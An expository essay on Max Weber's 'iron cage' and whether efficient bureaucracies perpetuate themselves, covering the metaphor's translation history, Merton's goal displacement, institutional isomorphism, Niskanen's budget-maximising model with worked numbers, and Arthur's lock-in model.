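# The iron cage: do efficient institutions perpetuate themselves and resist the people they serve?

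## What Weber meant by the iron cage, and the claims it contains

The iron cage is a metaphor for a social order that people built for their own purposes and can no longer leave. It comes from Max Weber (1864–1920), a German scholar and one of the founders of modern social science. Readers now mostly apply it to bureaucracy, meaning administration by trained, salaried officials who work under written rules, in a hierarchy, with fixed areas of competence. Weber used the word "bureaucracy" neutrally, though it is a complaint in everyday speech, and applied it to the state, large firms, political parties and the Catholic Church. He thought that bureaucracy spreads because it works well, and he feared that people would become unable to direct it or do without it. Later writers widened this fear into a suspicion of institutions in general. The newest form of that suspicion concerns AI, which might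 let an institution replace its human officials.

The metaphor rests on Weber's idea of rationalisation, the spread of calculation, general rules and expert method into more and more areas of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) lists double-entry bookkeeping, factory discipline and formal law among the examples. According to the entry, predictable law and administration support freedom by helping people plan their lives, but the same predictability can also threaten it by reducing people to cogs. Weber distinguished formal rationality, which concerns exact procedure, from substantive rationality, which concerns whether the result serves people's values, and an institution can have much of one and little of the other.

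### The cloak and the casing

Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, argued that the Puritans treated disciplined work in a calling as a religious duty, and that this discipline helped build modern capitalism. The religious motive then faded, but the economic order stayed and no longer needed it: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century Puritan minister, thought that concern for worldly goods should lie on the believer's shoulders like a light cloak that could be thrown off at any moment. Weber wrote that fate had turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel.

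The cloak image is partly Weber's own. Brühlmeier (2024), in *Das „stahlharte Gehäuse“*, searched Baxter's writings for the sentence Weber quotes and did not find it. In the nearest English passage, Baxter advises believers to keep worldly things loose about them like their upper garments, and an 1840 German translation mentions a cloak there. Weber seems to have condensed the thought and put it in quotation marks, as he often did.

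The phrase "iron cage" comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose English translation of Weber's book appeared in 1930. Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, compares Parsons's differing accounts of why he chose it. In 1975 Parsons could not clearly remember his reasons and called the phrase a rather free translation. Four years later he was fairly sure that he had consulted John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, in which a despairing sinner sits in an iron cage. Baehr objects to replacing Weber's shell with Bunyan's cage. A person might wear a shell, as they wear a cloak, but not a cage. Steel is a modern, manufactured material, while iron is ancient. Bunyan's prisoner suffers and knows why, while the people at the end of Weber's book are complacent specialists who think themselves the summit of civilisation. Baehr's main objection is that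 a cage leaves its prisoner otherwise unchanged, while a shell is part of the creature that lives in it. Douglass (2016), in *"Shell as Hard as Steel" (Or, "Iron Cage")*, also credits the cage to Parsons, not Weber.

The choice of translation matters because the two images call for different evidence. People in a cage would leave if they could, and a survey or a vote might reveal that. People who have grown into a shell may report that they are content. But if discontent counts as proof of the cage and contentment as proof of the shell, no evidence could count against the idea. A fair test of the shell would have to look at something other than mood, such as whether people still have the skills and alternatives to manage without the institution.

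The 1905 passage concerns the whole economic order of machine production, not offices or officials in particular. Weber thought this order might govern people's lives "until the last ton of fossilized coal is burnt". He also named new prophets and a rebirth of old ideals as possible futures alongside "mechanized petrification", and according to Brühlmeier he never chose among them.

Weber later extended the image to bureaucracy. In a 1906 essay on Russia, he described a casing that stood ready for a "new serfdom". In a 1918 work on parliament and government in Germany, which Baehr quotes, he called the factory a lifeless machine and bureaucratic organisation a living one, and wrote that together they were producing the casing of a future serfdom. People might have to submit to it if they came to regard good administration by officials as the only value that mattered. He thought abolishing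 private capitalism would not help, because state officials would then rule without any rival power to which a worker could turn. Baehr considers "the iron cage of bureaucracy" a false attribution. He suspects that writers have blended Parsons's phrase with the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that a few leaders with interests of their own come to run every large organisation. Baehr is plainly right about the 1905 book, but the phrase is fairly close to what Weber feared in 1918, provided it is read as a conditional possibility.

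### A benefit claim passes through an office

In the chapter "Bureaucracy" of *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber listed six features of modern officialdom: fixed jurisdiction, hierarchy, written files, specialised training, full-time work and general rules.

Suppose a bricklayer loses his job in November and applies for unemployment benefit. The law assigns such claims to his district's employment office and defines the office's powers over them. The office can demand wage records from his former employer, for example, but it has no power over his taxes or his marriage. Jurisdiction, in Weber's sense, means that rules set out duties and powers of command in advance. A clerk opens a file, so a colleague who has never met the bricklayer can decide the claim in January. Any payment will come from public funds, which the office keeps strictly separate from its staff's private money.

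The colleague has studied benefit law and passed an examination in it. She decides claims full time and expects a pension. Her salary is fixed, so she earns the same whether she grants the claim or refuses it. In many older administrations, officials lived off the revenues of their posts, so a decision could affect their income. She applies a general rule, perhaps twelve months of contributions within two years, and would apply it to the mayor's nephew as well. If she refuses, the bricklayer can appeal to the higher office that supervises her, although her superiors may not simply take over her work.

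If the bricklayer has contributed for only eleven months and three weeks because his employer went bankrupt, the rule excludes him, even if everyone in the office thinks he deserves the money. Weber conceded, in a parenthesis, that the bureaucratic apparatus makes it harder to handle each case as its particulars require. Here the officials follow the procedure correctly, but the benefit doesn't serve its purpose. Yet the same rigidity let the bricklayer work out his chances beforehand, and it prevents a richer applicant from buying a better answer.

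Weber's bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model that no real office matches exactly, as Weber knew. To build an ideal type, a scholar accentuates certain features of many real cases and joins them into a single consistent picture. "Ideal" means that the thing exists as an idea, and implies no approval. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, complain that many authors have mistaken the model for a description of actual offices or for a recommendation. Researchers use it by comparing a real office with the model and trying to explain the differences. A slow or corrupt agency therefore does not refute the model, though evidence can refute claims about what real bureaucracies do over time.

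Weber left several lists of the features of bureaucracy, including a ten-point list for officials, and Sager and Rosser doubt that his criteria are complete or coherent. *Post‐bureaucracy and Weber's "modern" bureaucrat* goes further and finds the components inconsistent, with no clear rule for deciding which belong. Anyone who reports a finding about "bureaucracies" should specify which features those organisations had.

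### Five claims that travel under one name

People who call an institution an iron cage may mean any of five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most modest claim is that the institution persists beyond its purpose. A case would support this if the need had disappeared, or another body met it better, and the institution continued anyway. Long life alone is not evidence, because a useful institution should last too. A fire brigade that has existed for two centuries is presumably still putting out fires. Researchers have to set the standard of usefulness before they look at cases, since people in almost any office can describe some purpose for it after the fact. If institutions without a current purpose close much sooner than institutions with one, that would count against the claim. Survival statistics are therefore useful only alongside some measure of purpose.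 Even if old agencies rarely close, the reason may be that the useless ones closed young.

A bolder claim is that the institution acquires interests of its own. Strictly, these interests belong to its staff. Weber observed that bureaucracy tends to give officials secure posts, orderly promotion and provision for old age, and that it promotes the rise of a distinct status group. He also saw that officials' wishes for security and promotion conflict, since strong rights to a post block the careers of ambitious colleagues. Most of the time, staff can serve their own interests by doing their jobs well, as when a clerk earns her pension by paying out benefits correctly. The claim is therefore best tested where the staff's interests and the institution's purpose diverge. It gains support if officials then invent new tasks to keep their posts, or treat the institution's survival as the goal. This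 is usually called goal displacement, in which a means to the institution's purpose becomes its purpose. Officials who recommend closing their own office, and then close it, are evidence against the claim. Internal papers and detailed case histories are the best sources. A growing budget is weak evidence by itself, because the number of claimants may have grown too.

Another claim is that the institution constrains its own officials, with the standard example being a clerk who believes that the bricklayer deserves his money but refuses him anyway. The claim would gain support if officials regularly carried out decisions they privately judged wrong, and if replacing all the staff left the decisions unchanged. It would lose support if two clerks with the same file often reached different answers, or bent the rule for a sympathetic case without consequences. Interviews, comparisons of decisions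 across officials, and experiments that place people under instructions can help test it. Some constraint is desirable, since the rule that binds the clerk also stops her from taking a bribe. The harm lies in errors that officials can see but cannot correct. *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* describes research, along lines that the sociologist Alvin Gouldner sketched in 1954, that rejects as too pessimistic the view that efficiency must bring alienation.

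This claim is in some tension with the one about officials' interests. Clerks completely bound by rules have little room to run an office for their own benefit. Both claims can be true of the same office only if the rules favour the staff, or if the people who write the rules are not the people who apply them.

The most politically important claim is that the governed, meaning the citizens, members, claimants or customers whom the institution exists to serve, can neither replace it nor steer it. People may have one of these powers without the other. Hardly any electorate could do without a tax office, but when parliaments change tax rates, the office collects the new ones. The claim can be tested against records of attempted reforms, closures and appeals. Evidence for it would be a clear decision by a legislature that leaves practice unchanged, or an office that keeps refusing similar claims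 after losing repeated appeals. Reforms that take effect and closures that succeed count against it. A failed closure doesn't necessarily support the claim, because taxpayers may want to shut an office that claimants want to keep. If the claimants prevail, one part of the public has outvoted another. This differs from lock-in, where a state of affairs has become very hard to reverse even when many of the people affected want to reverse it.

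The remaining claim is that a bureaucracy works for whoever controls the top. Weber's officials owe loyalty to an impersonal purpose rather than a person, and they work under strict subordination. A new master can therefore take over the staff, their files and their habit of obedience. Courpasson and Clegg, in *Dissolving the Iron Cages?*, link bureaucracy to the perpetuation of elite power. Changes of government or regime are good tests of the claim, as are unions and parties whose leaders must face their members. The claim holds if new leaders can quickly turn the same staff to ends that the public opposes. If the staff stall and outlast them, it fails, and the claim about officials' own interests looks stronger. If an office ignores voters, that alone doesn't show which claim is right, because its officials may be obeying nobody or obeying someone else.

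### Whether efficiency is the cause

Even if all five claims were true of some institution, they might have nothing to do with its efficiency. Weber attributed the advance of bureaucracy to its technical superiority. He considered it faster, more precise and more continuous than administration by local notables, who did the work as a sideline, or by committees, which had to compromise. He granted that salaried officials usually cost the treasury more than notables did. This explains why bureaucracy spreads, but not why it should then be hard to remove. That requires further argument, because a form of organisation that outperformed part-time notables need not outperform every later competitor.

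Levine, in *was Weber wrong about bureaucracy?*, remarks that people today would associate bureaucracy with bloat and waste and would blame its spread on the self-interest of bureaucrats, which is the opposite of Weber's explanation. Columbia Business School's *why bureaucratic organizations are surprisingly resilient* attributes that resilience to identity and legitimacy, since staff define themselves by their place in the structure and most people picture a company as a hierarchical chart.

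These explanations lead to different predictions. If efficiency protects institutions, then among offices with similar tasks the better performers should be harder to close, and a long decline in performance should make closure more likely. If the self-interest of officials protects them, survival should depend more on how numerous and well organised the staff are than on the quality of their work. If legitimacy protects them, organisations should keep the hierarchical form even where a looser one would serve them better. The causes may also change over an institution's life. An office can win its position by good work and keep it later by other means, so researchers who measure performance only once, late in the office's history, could easily confuse the two.

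## Arguments that efficiency breeds permanence

Weber argues for the permanence of bureaucracy in only a few paragraphs of *Economy and Society*, under a heading about the "objective and subjective bases" of bureaucratic perpetuity. He writes that bureaucracy, once fully established, is among the social structures that are hardest to destroy. His argument from technical superiority to permanence relies on several further claims about officials, the public and whoever is in command, some of which would be just as true of an inefficient office. Readers often leave out these claims and treat permanence as a direct consequence of technical superiority.

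### From superiority to indestructibility

Weber compared developed bureaucracy to a machine and older kinds of administration to handwork. His argument for bureaucracy's permanence depends on a consequence of this efficiency, that people who act in an organised and calculated way will, other things being equal, defeat people who act as a crowd or out of communal feeling. Whoever controls a bureaucracy therefore has a powerful instrument against opponents who lack one. This advantage follows from efficiency, but it is relative to the alternatives. Weber noted that England was the slowest country to bureaucratise because its administration by notables was already well developed and suited to its tasks.

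Weber argued that a notable who tires of administration can go back to his estate, but a professional official depends on his office for income and has built his outlook around it. The official also performs only one small part of a process that the people at the top alone can start or stop. Weber inferred that all the officials share an interest in keeping the apparatus going. This inference depends on how officials earn their living, not on how well they work. Clerks with good pensions in a badly run office would have the same interest, and perhaps a stronger one if no other employer wanted them.

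The public cannot easily do without the officials. Their work rests on training, specialisation and long practice, so chaos follows if it stops, and the public can't quickly find replacements among its own members. Weber thought this applied to large private firms as well as to the state. Efficiency matters because a society that hands a task to good specialists gradually loses the amateurs who used to do it. But this argument depends on the work stopping suddenly. A government that spends two years training a successor body before it closes an office may avoid the chaos.

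Some of Mikhail Bakunin's anarchist followers hoped to abolish property rights and domination together by destroying public records. Weber called this naive because people's habit of following the accustomed rules would outlive the documents. He observed that commanders appeal to the same trained obedience when they reassemble a scattered army unit, as do governments when they restore order after a revolt. Subjects and officials share this habit, and a mediocre administration could presumably instil it as well as an excellent one.

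Finally, because officials serve an office and not a person, the apparatus will work even for an enemy who occupies the country and replaces only the top officials. Bismarck had spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, and was surprised that they carried on unperturbed after he resigned. Weber concluded that coups d'état were replacing revolutions, with France as his example. A new ruler takes over the top posts and keeps the rest of the apparatus, because building a new order from nothing has become too difficult. State control of modern communications adds to the difficulty. In Persia, for example, telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities.

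This conclusion concerns the survival of administration by officials. It has little bearing on who rules, what policies they follow or whether any particular office lasts. A state could change rulers five times, or merge half its ministries, and its bureaucracy would still be permanent in Weber's sense. The example of the occupier is also a favorable case for the argument. Weber explained that officials keep working under an occupation because everyone has a vital interest in it, including the enemy, who presumably wants the taxes collected and the trains running. It is harder to know what happens when a new ruler wants the officials to do something different.

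### Knowledge and the official secret

Weber thought that any political master is a dilettante compared with trained officials, whether the master is a king, a parliament, an elected president or a people that votes in referendums. According to Weber, Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. An absolute monarch is in some ways the weakest master, because he learns about his country only from his officials, while a constitutional king can compare their reports with public criticism.

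In his 1918 work on parliament and government, translated in *Political Writings*, Weber divided officials' knowledge into two kinds. Technical knowledge comes from specialist training, while official information consists of the concrete facts that reach officials through the bureaucracy. An outsider can learn benefit law from a textbook, for example, but not how many claims the employment office refused last winter. Officials protect such facts by declaring them secret. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but thought that officials defended it far beyond those fields without any functional reason.

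Beetham (1974), in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics*, takes an example from Weber's political articles. When Prussian politicians debated franchise reform, the statistical bureau held the census figures, so its officials could work out which voting rules would keep Social Democrats out of parliament and then present their proposal as the result of neutral calculation. Beetham finds in these articles a second explanation for the growth of bureaucracy, that officials push for it to gain power for themselves.

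The power officials get from expertise is at least partly a result of efficiency, since the knowledge that makes them good at their work also makes them hard to contradict. The power they get from secrecy also depends on laws or customs that let them withhold what they know, and a legislature can change those.

Masters have advantages too. Weber pointed out that a monarch can easily replace an inconvenient official, because ambitious juniors are always waiting for promotion. Officials without private wealth can seldom risk their posts. In 1899, conservative officials who sat in parliament defied the Kaiser over a canal bill, and the government suspended them for a time. Weber thought only officials from a powerful social class could keep up such resistance. An official's salary is therefore a reason both to preserve the office and to obey a superior who wants to change it. Business interests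 are another check on officials. Weber thought they knew their own field better than the state's experts did, because a firm that miscalculates may go under, whereas an official who gets a statistic wrong suffers no economic loss.

### What popular accounts leave out

Weber denied that being indispensable makes a group powerful. If it did, slaves would have held power wherever an economy ran on their labour and free people thought work degrading. In a 1906 letter to Robert Michels, who later formulated the iron law of oligarchy, he had made the same point against socialists who expected workers to gain power because the economy needed them. Indispensable people gain power only if they can withhold their work together, or credibly threaten to. Officials who are under strict discipline and hoping for promotion may find this nearly as hard as other workers do.

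For this reason, Weber left open whether bureaucracy was gaining power in the states where it was spreading. He called its position "overtowering" under normal conditions, but said one must examine each historical case to see how much weight the officials' own opinions carried. Counting officials, who already numbered in the millions, would not settle the matter.

He also thought that democracy both promotes bureaucracy and resists it. Citizens who demand equality before the law need general rules and salaried staff to apply them. But they also dislike a closed caste of officials, so they shorten terms of office and provide for the election and recall of officials. Weber wrote that democracy can thereby cause "palpable breaks" in the bureaucratic pattern. He expected administration to become less competent as a result, because elected officials owe their posts to party bosses, and he considered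 American judges appointed by presidents clearly better than elected ones. Beetham complains that Weber never considered that people might accept a less efficient administration for the sake of other values. This is a little unfair, because Weber's chapter describes democracies doing something close to that, though he plainly thought the result was not worth the lost efficiency.

According to Weber, a permanent bureaucracy also needs a continuous income, which for a state usually means stable taxation. When rulers paid officials in grain or other goods and the payments became irregular, the officials tended to take over the sources of revenue, and the organization stopped being a bureaucracy. Elsewhere, as Beetham reports, Weber made the stronger claim that bureaucracies which had achieved supremacy, as in China, Egypt and the late Roman Empire, disappeared only when the whole culture fell.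 These cases are few, and when an empire collapses it is hard to tell whether its bureaucracy had survived until then because nothing less could destroy it or only because taxes still paid for it.

### The cogs of 1909

Weber's most quoted remarks on the subject come from a debate in Vienna at the Association for Social Policy, a society of mostly academic reformers. The topic was municipal enterprise, which the earlier speakers had praised highly. One mayor described how his town raised revenue by selling cheaper tram tickets to people who used the public baths.

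In the speech, which *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909* gives in English, Weber accepted the reformers' premise, saying that no machinery in the world works as precisely or as cheaply as this human machine. But he feared that it turned each worker into a little cog who wonders only whether he can become a bigger one, and that a whole society might come to need order and grow helpless without it. He saw the nearest precedent in ancient Egypt and thought that nobody could stop the trend, so he asked what people could set against it to keep part of humanity free from a "parceling-out of the soul".

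Later in the speech, Weber said that France and America, with partly corrupt officials, had achieved more in foreign affairs than Germany had with its upright ones. This is hard to reconcile with his praise of the machine unless "efficiency" means two things. Officials may carry out instructions precisely while the country gets poor results, because the instructions were bad or nobody was there to give good ones. Weber's argument for permanence relies on efficiency as precise execution. A precise office could still lose public support if people judge it by results.

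Paul Kompert, a speaker from Vienna, objected that the complaint was really about Prussia, where a town had to ask state officials for permission to set up a water supply and where people treated officials as infallible. Beetham thinks the objection has some force. Weber treated Prussia as the most developed case of a general type, much as Marx had treated the Lancashire cotton industry. But we cannot tell from one country alone which of its features belong to bureaucracy in general and which come from its own history.

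### The remedies Weber proposed

By 1918, Weber had a practical answer to part of the problem. He argued that good officials carry out decisions whether or not they agree with them, while politicians fight for support and take personal responsibility for the outcome. Germany had put people with the habits of officials into political posts. As one result, Beetham recounts, members of the government tolerated or even instigated a series of provocative public statements on foreign affairs by Kaiser Wilhelm II, but never took responsibility by resigning.

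Weber wanted parliament to have a right of inquiry, with committees that could question officials and experts under oath, demand files and inspect offices. He expected members to use it only occasionally, because the threat would usually be enough to make administrative chiefs explain themselves. He knew that diligent amateurs could achieve a good deal even without this right. Eugen Richter, a liberal member of the Reichstag, the German parliament, had mastered the budget so thoroughly that he could trace the war minister's spending down to the last canteen.

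The other remedy was to make parliament a place where political leaders could rise. The constitution barred anyone from sitting in both the Reichstag and the Bundesrat, the council of the state governments, so a party leader who joined the government had to give up his seat and lost much of his following. Weber believed that people with a talent for leadership were going into banks and heavy industry instead. He argued that if parliament shared in government, they would have a reason to enter it, and years of committee work would teach them how the administration operated. He thought the minister should choose the ends, but the permanent undersecretary should still know more about the technical means.

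Germany later adopted the right of inquiry. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* describes it as an integral part of both the Weimar constitution and the postwar one. Munchow writes that committees investigating the security services have largely unrestricted access to classified material and that witnesses must appear, though the agencies sometimes hesitated to disclose sensitive information. If a legislature can open an intelligence service's files, secrecy is not an unalterable part of bureaucracy. But the legal right is not enough. The Weimar Reichstag had it, yet the army and the bureaucracy kept much of their autonomy. An inquiry also needs members who want the answers, and a governing majority may prefer not to embarrass its own ministers.

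### How rules become ends

In Weber's account, officials preserve the bureaucracy because their livelihood depends on it. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described how conscientious officials might lose sight of an office's purpose without any selfish motive. Merton accepted most of Weber's account of what bureaucracy does well but thought the account almost wholly neglected bureaucracy's internal strains.

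In Merton's classic account of goal displacement, an office can work reliably only if its staff follow the rules very consistently. Managers therefore encourage a stronger sense of duty towards the rules than the work strictly requires, which Merton compared to the margin of safety an engineer builds into a bridge. Staff then gradually transfer their devotion from the purpose of the office to the details of its procedures. This does little harm in the ordinary cases the procedures were designed for. But when a case arises that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, staff apply the rule anyway and defeat its purpose. The discipline that makes the office efficient in general thus makes it inefficient in particular cases.

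Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that his time in Antarctica had broken that residence, although he had travelled with an American expedition, on a ship under the American flag, to a base called Little America. The ruling had some justification, because the naturalisation bureau had no authority to declare part of Antarctica American soil, and most people would not want it to claim that authority.

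Merton thought the structure of a career strengthens the tendency. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension encourage caution. Officials who expect to rise together have little reason to compete, and they defend one another against outsiders. If a newly elected politician offends them, they may withhold information or send more documents than the politician can read. Merton also borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's term "trained incapacity" for skills that become a handicap when circumstances change.

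Of these arguments, Merton's ties the trouble most closely to efficiency, because the discipline that makes an office reliable also makes it rigid. But it explains why a way of working persists rather than why an organisation does. Rigid offices make mistakes that anger people, and opponents can use those mistakes as a reason to close the offices. For rigidity to make an office permanent, outsiders must also be unable to punish its failures, perhaps because it has no competitor or its clients have little political influence. Merton's essay also relies on illustrations, so it doesn't show how common goal displacement is.

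### Likeness without efficiency

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, rejected efficiency as the main force behind modern bureaucratisation. They asked why organisations are so similar, and answered that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market in driving bureaucratisation. Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* notes that they considered bureaucratisation already achieved. They therefore had to explain why organisations kept growing more alike afterwards. They called this growing similarity isomorphism and proposed three processes that produce it.

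Coercion comes from those an organisation depends on. A charity with a loose, collective structure may appoint a director and an accountant because its government funder insists on dealing with them. Imitation occurs when managers cannot tell what works and copy an organisation that seems successful. DiMaggio and Powell mention a public television station that adopted a corporate divisional structure. Its executives doubted that the structure was more efficient, and it duplicated some services, but they expected it to impress the companies they dealt with. Professional norms spread through training and recruitment. Hospital managers who attend the same few schools and move between the same employers will tend to see the same arrangements as proper.

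In this account, managers may all act sensibly as they try to improve their organisations or secure funding, but together they make the organisations more alike. The theory predicts that organisations will grow more similar where they depend on a single source of funds, where their goals are vague, where nobody is sure which methods work, and where professional training is strong.

Studies of how practices spread give the theory partial support. *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) examines how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted it quickly where their state required it, which is consistent with coercion, and gradually elsewhere. There, a city's characteristics predicted early adoption, which suggests that early adopters had practical reasons. Those characteristics did not predict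 later adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker inferred that cities had come to adopt the reform because a proper city was expected to have it.

*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) found a similar sequence in more than 2,700 American hospitals that took up total quality management, a method for improving routine work. Early adopters tailored the method to their own needs and became more efficient, while later ones tended to adopt the standard version and gained legitimacy. This is stronger evidence than the study of cities because it covers the consequences of adoption as well as its timing. The cities that adopted late may have had practical reasons that nobody measured. *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (Mizruchi and Fein, 1999) found that researchers who tested the theory had also concentrated on imitation, often without ruling out coercion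 as an explanation for the same pattern.

The two diffusion studies fit a mixed account, in which a practice first spreads because it is efficient and then spreads further because organisations conform. They do not show that conformity keeps any particular organisation going. Conformity may even make organisations easier to replace, since a new agency with familiar departments and job titles can take over with little disruption. The theory is better at explaining why a reformer who closes one bureaucracy so often founds another.

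### When a better office comes along

The role of efficiency is easiest to judge when efficiency is a reason to close an existing office. Suppose that the tax authority already holds everyone's wage records and could pay unemployment benefit automatically, at half the cost of the employment office that handled the bricklayer's claim. If only efficiency mattered, the government should close the employment office.

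The staff would want to keep the employment office, but they would need influence to do so, such as a strong union or a minister who fears losing seats in the district. Replacing the office could disrupt payments, and a month without them would leave families unable to pay the rent, though the government could reduce this risk by running the old and new systems side by side for a while. The staff may also know things that no file contains, such as which local employers falsify their records, and a parliamentary inquiry might not learn these things even from willing witnesses. Some clerks may sincerely believe, as Merton would expect, that the purpose of the benefit is to interview every claimant. The minister may hesitate simply because every neighbouring country has an employment office.

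An inefficient office could have every one of these protections. Past efficiency adds some protection because people come to rely on an office that works well and let their other arrangements lapse, so closing it does more damage at first. This is the part of Weber's argument for permanence that depends on good performance. Reliance makes replacing the office disruptive but not impossible, and it protects the office less as the advantage of a new one grows. Weber did not say how large that advantage would have to be, or how quickly the disruption from leaving would grow as people adapt to the office they have.

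## Formal models of growth, inertia and lock-in

Weber did not quantify his argument that bureaucracy is permanent. Later economists and sociologists built models for calculating, at least in hypothetical cases, how far an office will grow, how large a lead protects an arrangement from its rivals, or how rigid the surviving organisations in a group will be. Each model isolates one mechanism, and only the model of growth assumes that officials put their own interests ahead of the public's.

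### An office that takes the largest budget it can get

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials try to maximise their office's total budget. In his view, salary, reputation and power all rise with the budget, but so does a public-spirited official's chance of changing anything, so officials need not be greedy to want a larger one. He also assumed that a government office offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole year's output for a whole year's budget. The sponsor therefore cannot stop buying when the next unit is not worth the price, as a shop's customers can, and the office has the power of a monopolist who makes an all-or-nothing offer.

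Suppose the employment office runs training courses for people like the bricklayer. Q courses are worth 100Q − Q² thousand euros to the legislature and cost 60Q thousand to run. The first course is worth 99 thousand, and each further course is worth 2 thousand less than the one before, because the office starts with the people who will gain most. The twentieth course adds 61 thousand and costs 60 thousand, but the twenty-first would add only 59 thousand, so the legislature does best with 20 courses. If it pays what they cost, it spends 1.2 million euros on courses worth 1.6 million, a gain of 400,000.

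The officials want the largest budget that the legislature will accept, and it will accept anything up to the full value of the courses. They can therefore add courses until the total value only just covers the total cost. Setting 100Q − Q² equal to 60Q gives Q = 40. The budget and the value of the courses are then both 2,400, so the surplus of 400 has disappeared. The fortieth course cost 60 and added 21 in value. The office runs twice as many courses as it should, but as Niskanen pointed out, an auditor would find no waste, because the office runs each course as cheaply as anyone could.

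A legislature that knew the true costs would ask for 20 courses at a total cost of 1,200. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* why this does not happen in the model. Only the officials know what the work costs, so they can exaggerate the cost of any smaller programme. They might report that 20 courses would cost nearly 1,600. The result depends heavily on this secrecy, which Weber called the official secret.

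If the cost of a course falls to 40, the legislature does best with 30 courses, but the officials stop at 50, because a further course would add nothing to the value and so nothing to the budget. They receive 2,500 for work that needs only 2,000, and can spend the other 500 as they like. Niskanen inferred that officials in new offices watch costs closely, while those in older offices, or in offices with fast-growing demand, do not care about costs. Age matters here only because demand may have grown, or costs fallen, since the office opened.

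Niskanen also expected the pressure to keep such an office to come mainly from its staff and suppliers. He reasoned from a numerical example in which the price of labour and materials rises as the office buys more of them. The suppliers of both gain 3,472, compared with 1,250 if a competitive industry did the work, while the public's gain falls from 5,000 to nothing.

This theory explains growth but is rather weak at explaining permanence. A legislature that gains nothing from 40 courses would lose nothing by closing the office, and if the courses became even slightly less valuable, it would do better to close it. Officials who cared about the office's survival would leave the legislature some of the surplus.

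### Whether officials want larger budgets

The officials in the example hold all the bargaining power. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, objects that Niskanen's result holds only for an office that can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit. *The sponsor strikes back* points out that the sponsor can also bluff, by understating how much it wants the service or by publicly committing to a lower figure. If the legislature convinces the officials that the courses are worth only 80Q − Q², the largest budget they can get is 1,200, for exactly 20 courses, and the legislature keeps the whole surplus of 400.

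Niskanen proposed making offices compete for one another's work, paying top officials less as their budgets grew, or contracting the work out to private firms. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe doubt that competition or privatisation would necessarily help. They examine the range of bargains an office and a legislature might reach, and find that officials who maximise budgets need not produce too much. In their model, the legislature does more than the officials to determine how government grows.

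Niskanen proposed testing his theory by comparing public and private bodies that do similar work, such as hospitals or refuse collectors. He admitted that this would be difficult, because potential competitors may make a public body behave well, and a defence department has no private equivalent. Later evidence mostly counts against the theory. Government departments have not generally gained staff and money over time, and in many countries they have shrunk. Senior American federal officials preferred less spending than the public did in most broad areas, including those their own departments handled. Neither finding is decisive, because a shrinking office can still be too large, and officials may not tell researchers what they tell budget committees. But the second finding is a problem for a theory based on what officials want.

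Niskanen later changed the officials' motive. According to adambrown.info's *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, his revised officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the difference between what the sponsor pays and the least the work could cost. This reverses the prediction about size. The discretionary budget is zero with 40 courses and largest with 20, where it can reach 400, so the officials would now run the right number of courses and charge up to 1,600 for them. The first version of the theory therefore supports the complaint that government does too much, while the second supports the complaint that it costs too much.

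The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy rejected budget maximisation altogether. In his "bureau-shaping" model, senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than how much money they administer. They would rather advise on policy in small, elite units close to ministers than run large operations, which have many staff and many things that can go wrong. The head of the employment office might therefore hand the training courses to a separate agency and keep thirty policy advisers. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) also criticises the early models for assuming a badly uninformed legislature.

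Shaw (2004), in *Shaping bureaucratic reform down-under*, tested Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model on reforms of New Zealand's public service. The model explained the restructuring of several departments and the motives of some senior officials, but it did not capture how varied officials' motives were or how much influence ministers had. In Britain, the government moved much of its administrative work into separate "Next Steps" agencies from the late 1980s, as the model predicts, but interviews with senior civil servants indicate that politicians did more than officials to create the agencies.

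An office run by self-interested officials may thus grow, or its own chiefs may break it up. To predict which will happen, a researcher has to find out what the officials want and whether their ministers will allow it.

### When one option gets too far ahead

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a kind of lock-in that can arise without officials. He wrote about technologies, but the reasoning applies to any arrangement that improves as more people adopt it. In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Each knows exactly what the options are worth at that moment, chooses the better one and keeps it.

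Suppose towns are choosing between two systems for keeping benefit records, A and B. Half the towns are rural and half industrial. A rural town initially values A at 10 and B at 5, while an industrial town values A at 5 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a system's value, because its makers learn from experience. At first every town follows its own preference. But if enough rural towns happen to choose early, A may get 11 towns ahead. That lead adds 5.5 to A's relative value, which is more than an industrial town's initial preference of 5 for B, so the next industrial town chooses A and extends the lead to 12. Once either system leads by more than 10, every later town chooses it.

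Until then the lead changes at random, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. By random-walk theory, one system will eventually get 11 ahead, on average after 121 towns have chosen. Someone who knew every town's preferences could predict that one system would take over, but not which one, because that depends on the order in which the towns arrive. Arthur called such accidents of timing "small events".

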